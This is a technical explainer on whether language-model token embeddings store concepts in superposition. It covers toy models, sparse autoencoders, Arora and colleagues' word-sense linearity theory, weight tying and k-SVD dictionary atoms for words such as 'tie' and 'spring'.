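# Superposition and sparse dictionary learning on language model token embeddings

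## What does it mean for concepts to be superposed in a token embedding?

A language model represents each token, or piece of text, as a vector (a list of numbers). A token's first vector, its embedding, comes from a fixed table, so "bank" has the same embedding in a sentence about loans as in one about rivers. According to the superposition hypothesis, each embedding is a sum of a few concept directions from a set shared by all the embeddings, and this set contains more directions than a vector has numbers. If so, sparse dictionary learning, a family of methods for finding such directions, should recover the set from the table alone.

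*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, traces the modern notion of superposition to work on embeddings by Arora and colleagues and by Goh. Much of the later work has studied the inner layers of networks instead. Superposition has not been established in large language models, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls it a hypothesis.

### Tokens, rows and the residual stream

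A language model works on tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A common word is usually one token and a rare one several. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019, is a standard model to study in this field. Its embedding matrix has 50,257 rows, one for each token in its vocabulary, and 768 columns, according to the default settings that Hugging Face documents. Training adjusts these numbers, about 38.6 million of them, together with the rest of the network. When the model processes a token, it looks up the token's row. That row is the token embedding, and it is the same whatever the neighbouring words are.

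The row then becomes the first term in a running sum called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream at each position as the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. GPT-2 also adds a vector for the token's position in the text. Each of GPT-2 small's twelve layers takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. Because layers only add to the stream, the embedding remains part of the sum through the last layer, unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative.

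An attention head is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. At the position of "bank", a head assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one, takes a linear projection of the residual stream at each, and adds the weighted average of these projections to the stream at "bank". If "river" appears two words earlier and receives a large weight, the head can add information about rivers to the stream at "bank". GPT-2 small has twelve such heads in each layer, all of which come after the embedding.

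GPT-2 uses the same matrix to look up input token embeddings and to compute a score for every candidate next token at the output. In the thread *Maybe lm_head was set to be equal to wte transpose?*, a commenter shows this from OpenAI's code. The structure of each row in GPT-2's matrix must therefore serve both purposes. Other models use two separate matrices.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents: that a noun is plural, say, or that a name is French. The working assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the vector space. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction of its own. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear when the features present at once simply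 add up:

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

Here x is the vector, f₁, f₂ and so on are the feature directions, and each a is the strength of one feature. As an invented example, the row for "Paris" might be the sum of a city direction, a French direction and a direction for capitalised words. The same authors considered three definitions of "feature" and were not firmly attached to any of them. The lack of a settled definition matters less for embeddings than elsewhere, because the only input to the table is the identity of the token. A feature of the table is therefore a list of 50,257 strengths, one per token, and nearly all of them are zero if the feature is rare.

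If we rotated the residual stream, and adjusted every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. Nothing therefore singles out the 768 coordinates of an embedding over any other set of axes. A single coordinate need not mean anything, and the useful directions have to be found in some other way.

If the feature directions are all perpendicular, the dot product of x with f₁ returns a₁, because the other features contribute nothing. But a space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions. With more features than that, some directions must overlap, and the dot product for one feature picks up a little of the others, which is called interference. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues,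 2026) uses a definition that also requires that a single decoder be able to recover every feature to within a set tolerance. Without this requirement, the definition would include sets of directions whose features no decoder could separate.

A high-dimensional space has room for many directions that are nearly orthogonal. Two directions chosen at random in 768 dimensions have a typical overlap of about 0.036 (one over the square root of 768), where 1 would mean that they coincide. If twenty features are present at strength 1, the interference they cause in the reading of another feature is typically about 0.16. With two hundred present, it is about 0.51, half the size of a real signal. The scheme is therefore limited less by the total number of features than by the number present at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives the general result that, when only a few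 features are active on any input, a model can store and read back a number of features that grows exponentially with the dimension.

### Three features in a plane

The smallest interesting case fits on paper. Put three directions of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−½, √3/2), f₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The dot product of any two of the three directions is −½. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, then x = f₁, and the dot products of x with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. The two values of −½ are interference, because those features are absent. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged, removes this interference and gives the correct strengths, 1, 0 and 0. Two dimensions can therefore hold three features without loss, provided only one is present at a time.

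If the first two features are both present at strength 1, their vectors sum to (½, √3/2), and the dot products are ½, ½ and −1. The ReLU changes the −1 to 0, which leaves the right pair of features, each at half its true strength. The result is worse when the strengths are unequal. If the first feature has strength 1 and the second 0.4, their dot products are 0.8 and −0.1, so the ReLU removes the second feature. If all three have equal strength, the vectors sum to zero. Shi and colleagues, who work through the same triangle, point out that no decoder can then distinguish all three features being present from none being present.

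The decoder causes some of this damage. When at most two features are present and strengths cannot be negative, each point in the plane corresponds to only one combination of features, so an exhaustive search would recover both features at full strength. If negative strengths are allowed, a search for the fewest features would explain f₁ + f₂ as f₃ at strength −1, because f₁ + f₂ equals −f₃ and one feature is fewer than two.

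Whether the triangle is better than storing only two features depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is present at strength 1 with probability p, independently of the others. Storing two features perpendicularly and always reading the third as absent gives an average squared error of p. The triangle gives an error of 1.5p² + 1.5p³, which is about 66 times smaller at p = 0.01. The two errors are equal at about p = 0.46, and above that the triangle is worse.

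Elhage and colleagues found in 2022 that networks can learn this tradeoff through training alone. Their toy network uses a matrix W to compress a list x of n feature values into m dimensions, then reconstructs the list as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where b is a list of learned offsets. The training loss is the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. In one experiment the network had twenty features of declining importance and five dimensions. When most features were active most of the time, it stored only the five most important, each in its own perpendicular direction. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions and later in other arrangements. When it stored five equally important sparse features in two dimensions, their directions formed a regular pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never stored more features than it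 had dimensions, however sparse they were.

A linear probe's failure to find a concept in a token's vector doesn't show that the concept is missing, because a non-linear decoder can recover some features much more accurately than any linear one. If two features are stored at opposite ends of a single line and each is present one time in a hundred, the formula of Shi and colleagues gives a recovery of about 99 per cent of each feature's variance for a ReLU decoder. The best linear decoder recovers 50 per cent, and no more however rare the features are. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) uses this difference to distinguish linear superposition, which a linear decoder can undo, from non-linear superposition.

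Unlike an embedding matrix, the toy network only has to reproduce a list of features that the experimenters made up. Nobody gives a language model such a list. The paper says it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks."

### Two claims that share a name

People who say that token embeddings are in superposition may mean either of two things. The first is that the tokens themselves are the features. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses this meaning. It "treat[s] tokens as atomic features", so the number of features is the size of the vocabulary. The paper examines four families of open models, from around 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and measures the overlap between token vectors in the output matrix, which in GPT-2 is also the embedding matrix. The average squared overlap falls roughly in proportion to one over the dimension, as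 the paper's toy model predicts. Superposition in this sense follows almost entirely from having more tokens than dimensions. GPT-2 small's embedding matrix has 50,257 rows and 768 dimensions, so the rows cannot all be perpendicular unless nearly all of them are zero.

The other claim, and the subject here, is that each token's vector is itself a sum of a few concepts that are not tokens and that many tokens share. Mendel compares the two claims in *jake mendel's shortform*, a thread of research notes. He observes that the rows of the matrix are already one sparse basis for the vectors, since every vector is exactly one row. He finds this unsatisfactory because "the embedding learns something", which could be a larger-than-necessary set of non-token directions, with each row a sum of only a few of them.

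The two claims explain overlap between embeddings differently. Suppose the rows for "cat" and "dog" point in rather similar directions. If tokens are the features, the similarity is interference caused by fitting many tokens into too few dimensions. If tokens are sums of shared concepts, the similarity carries information, because both rows contain an animal direction and a pet direction. The measurement by Liu and colleagues cannot show which explanation is right, because it averages over all pairs of tokens, about 1.26 billion in GPT-2, and hardly any of those are pairs like "cat" and "dog".

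The rows could be sparse sums of shared concepts without any need for superposition. With 300 concepts, for example, each concept could have its own orthogonal direction in 768 dimensions. That structure would still be useful, but the full hypothesis requires more than 768 shared concepts, or at least more than the number of dimensions the embeddings actually use. That number may be much smaller than 768, because Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found that token embeddings in the larger models they examined were concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the available dimensions.

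Mendel also points out that the usual account of superposition doesn't explain how shared concepts got into the embedding's rows. In that account, part of a network computes features and then packs them into fewer dimensions than there are features, but the network computes nothing before the embedding.

### Polysemy, polysemanticity, superposition

Polysemy, polysemanticity and superposition are easy to confuse. A word is polysemous if it has several senses, as "bank" does. A neuron in a model, or a feature in a learned dictionary, is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Superposition is one explanation of such neurons. If a model represents more features than it has neurons, some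 neurons must respond to several features.

Superposition is not the only explanation for polysemantic neurons, as *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* argues. The simplest alternative is a rotation. If two features lie on perpendicular directions, one per neuron, and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, and rotating them back gives each neuron a single feature again. Bricken and colleagues describe a network with only one neuron, which can be on or off, and four mutually exclusive situations, each calling for a different next token. The loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one situation and about 0.7 if it fires for two. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron, even though superposition is impossible in this network.

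An unlucky rotation of the embedding space can give a single coordinate several unrelated meanings, so such a coordinate is not evidence of superposition. Polysemy also does not correspond exactly to either superposition or mixed coordinates. The embedding of an unambiguous word like "Paris" could still be a sum of several concepts, and the embedding of an ambiguous word could in principle be a single direction that later layers map to different senses in different sentences. Early work on sparse coding of word vectors examined whether the senses of an ambiguous word are separate summands in its vector.

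### Finding the directions

Sparse dictionary learning turns the hypothesis into a procedure. Given many vectors x, it looks for one set of directions f₁, f₂, …, the same for all the vectors, such that for each x

x ≈ Σⱼ aⱼfⱼ, with only a few of the aⱼ different from zero.

The set of directions is called the dictionary, and each direction is an atom. Both the atoms and their strengths are unknown. When there are more atoms than dimensions, infinitely many combinations reproduce any given x, so the problem has a definite answer only if we also require that few strengths be nonzero. Even when the atoms are known, finding the sparsest combination exactly is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works in every case.

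A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a cheap approximation. It is a network with one hidden layer, and each hidden unit stands for an atom. In the form that Bricken and colleagues use, the encoder computes all the strengths in one pass:

a = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + c)

The decoder then rebuilds the vector from them:

x̂ = W_d a + b

The columns of W_d are the atoms, b is an offset common to all the vectors, and c sets how strong a match must be before an atom counts as present. Training adjusts all of these to reduce the loss

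‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |aⱼ|

in which the first term punishes bad reconstruction, the second punishes the use of atoms, and λ sets the balance. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, use a variant in which the encoder and decoder share a single matrix. They also hold every atom to a fixed length, because the network could otherwise make the atoms longer and the strengths smaller, and so dodge the penalty. With a shared matrix and no offsets, the encoder is precisely the decoder of the triangle example, half-strength readings included.

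The penalty also distorts the result, because it applies to the size of every strength and so shrinks even those of atoms that belong in the embedding. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes two remedies. A gated SAE determines whether an atom is present separately from how strong it is, and applies the penalty only to the first step. A TopK SAE drops the penalty, keeps the K largest strengths and sets the others to zero.

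Bricken and colleagues preferred the SAE to a thorough search partly for speed, since they had eight billion vectors to process. They also thought a search might be "too strong" and recover features that the network itself cannot read. The embedding matrix of GPT-2 small has only 50,257 vectors, and Mendel suggests that full basis pursuit is probably feasible there. This method solves a separate optimisation for each vector to find the feature strengths with the smallest total size.

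A dictionary is judged by its L0, the number of atoms it uses to reconstruct a vector, usually averaged over all the vectors, and by its reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², which researchers often give as a share of the total variance. Either can be improved by worsening the other, so they should be reported together, and for an embedding matrix the dictionary size should be reported too. A dictionary of 50,257 atoms can copy the rows, which gives an L0 of 1 and no error but only treats each token as its own feature. A dictionary of any 768 independent directions also gives no error, with an L0 of up to 768, but because any such set works, the result reveals no structure in the rows. For the hypothesis of shared concepts to hold, there must be a dictionary between these extremes, with more than 768 atoms but far fewer than one per token, that reconstructs most rows closely from a handful of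 atoms each.

Shi and colleagues distinguish between reading values out of a vector, recovering the directions that generated it, and showing that the network uses those directions. Different dictionaries can reconstruct the same embedding rows about equally well, so good reconstruction does not prove that a dictionary has recovered the generating directions.

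## Why would training put several meanings into one vector?

No layer runs before the embedding, so any structure in a token's row must come from training. The best-developed theory of how training could produce a sum of meanings is about static word vectors, which methods such as word2vec and GloVe learn from which words occur near each other in text. Like an embedding row, a static word vector is the same in every sentence, but no network processes it afterwards.

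Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, proposed that the vector of an ambiguous word is a weighted sum of one vector per sense:

v_tie ≈ α₁v_tie1 + α₂v_tie2 + α₃v_tie3

The sense vectors are hypothetical. To obtain v_tie1, someone would have to relabel every "tie" in the corpus that means an article of clothing as a new word, "tie1", and train a vector for it. The paper calls its claim the Linearity Assertion. It is narrower than the superposition hypothesis, because a sum of three senses needs no more directions than the space has dimensions. It is also far from obvious, because word2vec and GloVe minimise non-convex objectives that don't explicitly require senses to add together.

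### Topics that emit words

The theory starts from a simple model of how text arises, which the same five authors introduced in *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2015). At each point in the text there is a topic, represented by a vector c. The topic takes a slow random walk, moving a little at each step, so that nearby words come from similar topics. Each word w has a fixed vector v_w, and the probability that topic c emits it is

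Pr(w | c) = exp(c · v_w) / Z_c

where Z_c is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. This rule is called log-linear because the logarithm of the probability is linear in c, apart from the Z_c term. It strongly favours words whose vectors point the same way as the topic: a dot product that is larger by 3 makes a word about twenty times as likely. A topic in the clothing direction will therefore emit "shoe", "jacket" and "tie" often.

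In the final version of their paper, published in 2018, Arora and colleagues changed this to a Gaussian random walk. The model draws the topic of each window of n words from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, then draws the n words independently from that topic, so word order within a window doesn't matter. The proofs also assume that Z_c is close to Z exp(‖c‖²) for some constant Z, which is reasonable if the word vectors point fairly evenly in all directions.

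Under these assumptions, Theorem 1 relates a word's vector to its average context:

v_w ≈ A · E[(v_w₁ + … + v_wₙ)/n, given that w is in the window]

Here E means the average over all windows containing w, and A is a matrix that is the same for every word. The proof calculates the expected topic of such a window in two ways.

1. Suppose we know only that w is in the window. By Bayes' rule, the probability of topic c is proportional to exp(v_w · c − cᵀ(½Σ⁻¹ + I)c), where I is the identity matrix. The exponent has a linear part and a quadratic part, so the distribution is Gaussian, and its mean is (Σ⁻¹ + 2I)⁻¹v_w.
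2. Suppose we know all n words. Each contributes its own linear term and its own factor of 1/Z_c, and the mean becomes (Σ⁻¹ + 2nI)⁻¹(v_w₁ + … + v_wₙ).
3. Averaging the answer from step 2 over all windows that contain w must give the answer from step 1. Setting the two equal and solving for v_w gives the theorem, with A = n(Σ⁻¹ + 2I)(Σ⁻¹ + 2nI)⁻¹.

The matrix A corrects for very common topics. For a window of n words, it multiplies the average context by (n + 2nλ)/(1 + 2nλ) along a direction in which topics have variance λ. When n is 20, this factor is about 14.6 for λ = 0.01 and about 1.05 for λ = 10, so A shrinks the most variable directions relative to the others. In practice, these are the directions of words like "with" and "the". Arora and colleagues grouped 1,000 Wikipedia windows containing the word "access" into five clusters. The words nearest to one cluster's centre were "and",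 "a", "to" and "the". After they applied A, the nearest words were "access", "accessible", "allowing" and "provide".

### Why the senses average

Theorem 2 follows quickly. Suppose w has two senses, which occur f₁ and f₂ times in the corpus. Take a large random sample of windows containing w, average the word vectors in each window, and apply A to each average. By Theorem 1, the mean of the results approaches v_w. A fraction f₁/(f₁ + f₂) of the windows use the first sense, and the mean of their results approaches v_s₁, the vector that this sense would have had as a separate word. The remaining windows give v_s₂ in the same way. The mean over all the windows is the weighted mean over the two groups, so

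v_w ≈ f₁/(f₁ + f₂) · v_s₁ + f₂/(f₁ + f₂) · v_s₂

The argument depends on A being linear and the same for every word. If each word had its own A, the results for the two groups would not be the sense vectors.

Take "tie", with invented frequencies. Suppose that out of 1,000 occurrences 600 refer to clothing, 300 to a drawn match and 100 to the act of fastening. The theorem extends to three senses in the obvious way and gives

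v_tie ≈ 0.6 v_clothing + 0.3 v_match + 0.1 v_fasten

If the three sense vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular, their cosine similarities with v_tie are 0.88, 0.44 and 0.15. Two random directions in 300 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.06 in magnitude, so even the fastening sense stands out a little, but a sense that made up one occurrence in a hundred would not.

The model cannot hold exactly for both a word and its senses. If each sense follows the log-linear rule, the probability of "tie" under topic c is (exp(c · v_s₁) + exp(c · v_s₂)) / Z_c. No single vector v makes exp(c · v) equal to the numerator for every c unless the two senses have the same vector. Experiments therefore have to determine whether Theorem 1 is still a good approximation for ambiguous words.

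The 2016 version of the paper contains a different formula, which is kinder to rare senses. It concerns two unrelated words merged into one, where the first is r times as common as the second, and it assumes vectors fitted to pointwise mutual information (PMI). PMI is the logarithm of how many times more often two words occur together than they would by chance. The formula is

v_w ≈ (1 − k₁ log(1 + 1/r)) v₁ + (1 − k₂ log(1 + r)) v₂

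with k₁ and k₂ small constants. The merged word is 1 + r times as common as the rarer original, so its PMI with each of the rarer word's neighbours is lower by log(1 + r). Because this is a subtraction of a logarithm, the rarer word loses much less than its frequency would suggest. With r = 9 and both constants set to 0.25 for illustration, the coefficients are 0.97 and 0.42, where Theorem 2 would give 0.9 and 0.1. The two results agree that the vector is a linear combination and disagree about the weights.

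### The three tests

Arora and colleagues first tested Theorem 1. They sampled paragraphs from Wikipedia and, for each occurrence of a word, took a weighted average of the GloVe vectors in the surrounding 20-word window, giving frequent words less weight. They then averaged the results over all of the word's occurrences to get its average context. They fitted the linear map A by regression on two thirds of the words and used it to predict the vectors of the remaining third. The average cosine similarity between predicted and actual vectors was 0.94 with 250,000 paragraphs and 0.96 with a million. Without the linear map, it was about 0.58.

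This is strong evidence that one linear map takes contexts to vectors, because the test words were not used to fit it. It is weaker evidence for the Gaussian explanation, because the regression could have produced any matrix, not just the one derived from Σ in the theorem.

The Linearity Assertion is harder to test because the true sense vectors are unknown, so the researchers made artificial ambiguous words. They trained vectors on Wikipedia, picked random pairs of words, and replaced each pair with a single new word throughout the corpus. They then trained vectors for the new words while holding the vectors of the unmerged words fixed. The original vectors of the two merged words serve as the true sense vectors, so the researchers could check the prediction directly.

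| Pairs merged | Cosine similarity, GloVe | Cosine similarity, SN |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| 30,000 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

SN is an embedding method that the same group derived from the random-walk model. Merging 30,000 pairs makes most of the vocabulary ambiguous, which is closer to real language than the other two settings. In that setting, the prediction accounts for about 59 per cent of the squared length of a GloVe vector (0.77 squared). The test reveals less about the weights, because cosine similarity ignores length, and for two equally common words Theorem 2 and the logarithmic formula predict the same direction. The merged words are also unrelated, whereas the senses of a real word are often related, as with the tie someone wears and the act of tying it.

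The last test used real word senses from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary that gives a definition and example sentences for each sense. Arora and colleagues turned this text into a vector for each sense, using the same averaging and linear map as before. They then measured how close the word's own vector came to the span of its sense vectors, which is the set of all their weighted combinations. The average cosine between the word's vector and the nearest combination was between 0.72 and 0.76, depending on the embedding method. For a random vector and the span of three others in 300 dimensions, it would be about 0.1. This baseline is easy to beat, because vectors made from any ordinary English text share some directions. The senses of another word would make a stricter comparison. Roughly half of a typical vector's squared length lies outside the span. The test also can't show how much weight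 each sense has in the word's vector, because every weighted combination of the sense vectors lies in their span.

### From word vectors to embedding rows

Theorem 1 has no counterpart in transformer training. An embedding row affects the loss only through attention and all the later layers, and nothing forces it to be a linear function of its average context. But all the senses of a token still share one row, and the gradient for that row is the sum of the gradients from every occurrence, whatever the sense.

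We can see what this implies with a short calculation, which is an illustration and not a published theorem. Hold all the other weights in the model fixed and consider a single row e. Let p_s be the share of the token's occurrences that have sense s, and let e_s be the row that would be best if the token only ever had that sense. Suppose the average loss on those occurrences is quadratic in the row:

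L_s(e) = constant + ½(e − e_s)ᵀ H_s (e − e_s)

The matrix H_s is the curvature, which measures how fast the loss rises as the row moves away from e_s in each direction. The total loss is Σ p_s L_s(e). At its minimum the gradient is zero, so Σ p_s H_s(e − e_s) = 0, and if Σ p_s H_s is invertible the row settles at

e* = (Σ p_s H_s)⁻¹ (Σ p_s H_s e_s)

If every sense has the same curvature H, then H cancels and e* = Σ p_s e_s, the frequency-weighted average of Theorem 2. Otherwise, each sense is weighted by its frequency times its curvature.

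Suppose "tie" means clothing 90 per cent of the time and a drawn match 10 per cent, and that each curvature is a single number. If the two senses have equal curvature, the match sense has a weight of 10 per cent. Its weight rises to 50 per cent if its curvature is nine times that of the clothing sense, and falls to 1.1 per cent if its curvature is a tenth of the clothing sense's.

Curvatures are likely to differ because the model relies on the row more in some contexts than in others. In "the match ended in a 2–2 tie", attention can bring in the sporting sense from the earlier words, so it may matter little whether the row contains that sense, and the curvature is low. When a text begins with "Tie", the model has no earlier words, so its next prediction depends heavily on the row. A sense that usually follows clear clues may therefore be represented more weakly in the embedding than its frequency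 suggests.

Curvature can also differ by direction, and then the row need not be an average of the ideal rows. Suppose the ideal row is (1, 0) for clothing and (0, 1) for a drawn match. Each sense has curvature 1 along its own axis and 0.1 along the other, so moving the row along the other axis changes that sense's loss very little. With the same 90 and 10 per cent, the row ends up at about (0.99, 0.53), which keeps the common sense at almost full strength and the rare one at about half. Equal curvatures would give (0.9, 0.1).

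The 2016 derivation of the logarithmic formula works in much the same way. The error on the first word's neighbours depends almost entirely on the vector's component along v₁, and the error on the second word's neighbours on its component along v₂, so one vector can fit both. This stops working when the first word is so common that the slight dependence of its error on other directions outweighs the second word. By the paper's estimate, that happens when the ratio of the first word's frequency to the second's approaches the number of dimensions.

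The calculation for a transformer row has several weak points. A real loss is roughly quadratic only near a minimum, and the ideal rows for two unrelated senses may be too far apart for that approximation to hold. The other weights also change during training, so later layers can adapt to whatever the row contains. A rare token may get too few updates for its row to reach the minimum.

For the senses in a sum to be concepts that many tokens share, the ideal row for "tie" as clothing also has to lie near the rows for "scarf" and "jacket". For static vectors, this follows from Theorem 1, since words with similar average contexts must have similar vectors. The usual argument for embedding rows is less exact. In *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, Press and Wolf (2016) expected similar words to have similar input rows because a network should react similarly to synonyms.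 If so, training can put shared concepts into the embedding table even though no earlier part of the network computes them, which answers Mendel's puzzle in principle.

### When one row has two jobs

When a model reuses its embedding matrix at the output, as GPT-2 does, token k's score is the dot product of its embedding v_k with the final vector h at that position, and its probability is proportional to exp(h · v_k). This is the topic model's log-linear rule with h in place of the topic, so this part of Arora and colleagues' theory describes the transformer's output exactly. Their theorems still do not follow, because they assume the topic is drawn from a Gaussian, while h is computed from ordered text through many layers.

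Predicting a token favours a sum of its sense vectors over their average. Suppose that, in text about clothing, h has a dot product of 8 with the clothing vector for "tie" and 0 with the match vector, and that the reverse holds in text about football. If the row for "tie" is the sum of the two vectors, "tie" scores 8 in both kinds of text. If the row is their average, "tie" scores 4, which makes it about 55 times less likely relative to any other token. The output role also shapes the row by the words that come before "tie", whereas the input role shapes it by how "tie" helps to predict the words that come after.

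Press and Wolf worked out how often each role updates a row in LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. An input row changes only when the network reads its word, while every output row changes at every prediction. The output row of the word that actually came next moves towards h, and every other output row moves away from h in proportion to the probability the model gave its word. A tied row, which serves both roles, receives the sum of the two updates. In a transformer, the loss at one position also reaches the input rows of earlier tokens through attention, but tokens absent from the text still get no input-side update.

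Tied rows should therefore resemble output rows more than input rows. Press and Wolf found this in their LSTMs by comparing which pairs of words were similar in each matrix. In their larger network, word-pair similarities in the tied matrix had a rank correlation of 0.77 with those in an untied model's output matrix and 0.45 with those in its input matrix.

Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, found the same in transformers. They compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. After fitting the best linear map between matrices, they found that the tied rows had an average cosine similarity of 0.719 with the untied output rows and 0.525 with the untied input rows. The two versions were trained on different editions of the dataset, which may explain some of the mismatch but does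 not obviously favour the output side. In a new tied training run, about 70 per cent of the gradient reaching the shared matrix in the first 1,000 steps came from its use as the output matrix.

To test whether this imbalance was the cause, Lopardo and colleagues multiplied the input gradients by five. After 10,000 steps, similarity to the untied input matrix had risen from 0.216 to 0.222, and similarity to the output matrix had fallen from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes are consistent with the imbalance being the cause, but they are small, and each setting had only one training run.

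A different complication with an untied input matrix is that it changes slowly during training. After 20,000 steps, the input rows of the untied OLMo-1B still had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 with their random starting values, compared with 0.56 for the output rows. Much of each input row at that stage is noise left over from initialisation, which no dictionary of concepts should be able to explain. Longer training reduces the problem, though probably least for rare tokens.

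Many small models tie their embedding and unembedding matrices, including Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2, according to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), while larger ones such as DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B do not. A dictionary learned from a tied matrix, such as GPT-2 small's, may group tokens because they are likely to occur in the same places, even if the first layers don't use what the tokens have in common.

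## Can sparse coding pull the senses of a word apart again?

Suppose the vector for "tie" is a weighted sum of sense vectors. We can't recover the sense vectors from that one vector alone, even if we know the weights. If v_tie = 0.6a + 0.4b, for example, we can choose any vector for a and satisfy the equation by setting b = (v_tie − 0.6a)/0.4. v_tie alone gives us no way to pick out the a that represents the clothing sense.

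Arora and colleagues got around this by splitting the vectors of all words at once. Since the clothing sense of "tie" should have a vector close to those of "shoe" and "jacket", one shared clothing direction can represent that component in all three words. They called these shared directions atoms of discourse, because each stands for a topic in their model of text. Each atom matches its topic only approximately. People judged two topics similar when the dot product of their vectors was above 0.85 and quite different when it was below 0.5, so a topic is more like a small region than an exact direction.

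Sharing atoms across words makes the problem much more constrained. If "tie" had five sense vectors of its own in 300 dimensions, we would have 1,500 unknown numbers and only 300 known ones to fit them to. A vocabulary of 60,000 words gives us 18 million known numbers. A shared dictionary of 2,000 atoms has 600,000 unknowns, and five strengths per word add another 300,000. That is about one unknown for every twenty known numbers, not counting the choice of which atoms each word uses. A dictionary this small can fit the word vectors closely only if they share a lot of structure.

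A different dictionary might still fit equally well. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a uniqueness theorem for an ideal case. Suppose every vector is an exact sum of at most K atoms with non-negative strengths, the atoms are distinct enough that those strengths can be recovered, and the data contain a rich variety of strengths for every combination of K atoms. Then no other dictionary describes the data exactly with fewer than K atoms per vector, and a dictionary with fewer atoms in total must use at least 2K of them for some vectors.

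No finite vocabulary can meet the condition about combinations. There are about 265 trillion ways to choose five atoms from 2,000, but only 60,000 words. The trivial dictionary that gives each word its own atom is also exact, which would be impossible if the theorem's conditions held. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the atoms found for word vectors are senses, so we have to examine what the method finds.

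### How k-SVD works

For word vectors v_w, atoms A₁, …, A_m and strengths α, the quantity to minimise is

Σ_w ‖v_w − Σⱼ α_wj Aⱼ‖², with at most k nonzero strengths for each word

Arora and colleagues solved this with k-SVD, an algorithm that Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *K-SVD*, developed for signals and images. It starts from an initial dictionary, often a random one, and alternates between two stages. The first keeps the atoms fixed and chooses a code, meaning a set of atoms and strengths, for each word. Since an exact search is impractical, a common choice is a greedy method called orthogonal matching pursuit:

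1. Find the atom best aligned with the word's vector, and subtract the part of the vector that this atom explains.
2. Find the atom best aligned with what is left.
3. Recalculate the strengths of all the chosen atoms together, so that they fit the original vector as closely as possible, and subtract their sum from it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the word has k atoms.

The second stage improves the atoms one at a time. To update a clothing atom, k-SVD takes only the words whose codes use it and subtracts the contributions of their other atoms from their embeddings. A singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way of factorising a matrix, then finds the single direction, and the strength for each word, that best fit what remains. These replace the atom's old direction and strengths. Words that did not use the atom are left out, so no code gains an extra atom.

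As an invented example in two dimensions, suppose the remainders are (3, 1) for "shoe", (3, −1) for "jacket" and (2, 0) for "tie", and the current atom is (0.8, 0.6). The best strengths for this atom are 3, 1.8 and 1.6, which leave a total squared error of 9.2. The SVD replaces the atom with (1, 0) and the strengths with 3, 3 and 2, which reduces the error to 2. In the next coding stage, another word may also fit the improved atom.

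If the coding stage always found the best code, neither stage could increase the error, and the algorithm would converge to a local minimum. Greedy coding removes this guarantee, although Aharon and colleagues saw convergence in all their experiments. The local minimum may also be a poor one, and they got better results by replacing rarely used atoms, and one of each nearly identical pair, with the worst-fitted examples.

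When k = 1, sparse coding reduces to ordinary clustering. If each word uses one atom at a strength of exactly 1, the coding stage assigns each word to its nearest atom. The second stage has no other contributions to subtract, so the new atom is the vector A that minimises Σ‖v_w − A‖² over the words assigned to it, which is their mean. Alternating these two stages is the k-means algorithm. If the strength can vary, as in Arora and colleagues' version, the clusters depend on the directions of the vectors and not on their lengths. In both cases "tie" has to go in either the clothes cluster or the football results cluster. Sparse coding with k = 5 can put it in both, so it amounts to clustering with overlapping clusters.

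### The atoms of "tie" and "spring"

Arora and colleagues ran k-SVD on 300-dimensional SN vectors that they had trained on 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They used about 2,000 atoms, with at most five per word, and interpreted each atom by looking at the words nearest to it. One atom's nearest words included "instagram", "twitter" and "facebook", and another's included "membrane", "mitochondria" and "cytosol". A third atom's included "slapping", "pulling" and "plucking". All nine words listed for that atom end in "-ing", so some atoms reflect grammatical form as well as topic.

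These are the atoms for two ambiguous words, with some of each atom's nearest words:

| Atom | "tie" | "spring" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | trousers, blouse, waistcoat | beginning, until, months |
| 2 | season, teams, league | dampers, brakes, suspension |
| 3 | scoreline, goalless, equaliser | flower, flowering, lilies |
| 4 | wires, cables, electrical | creek, brook, river |
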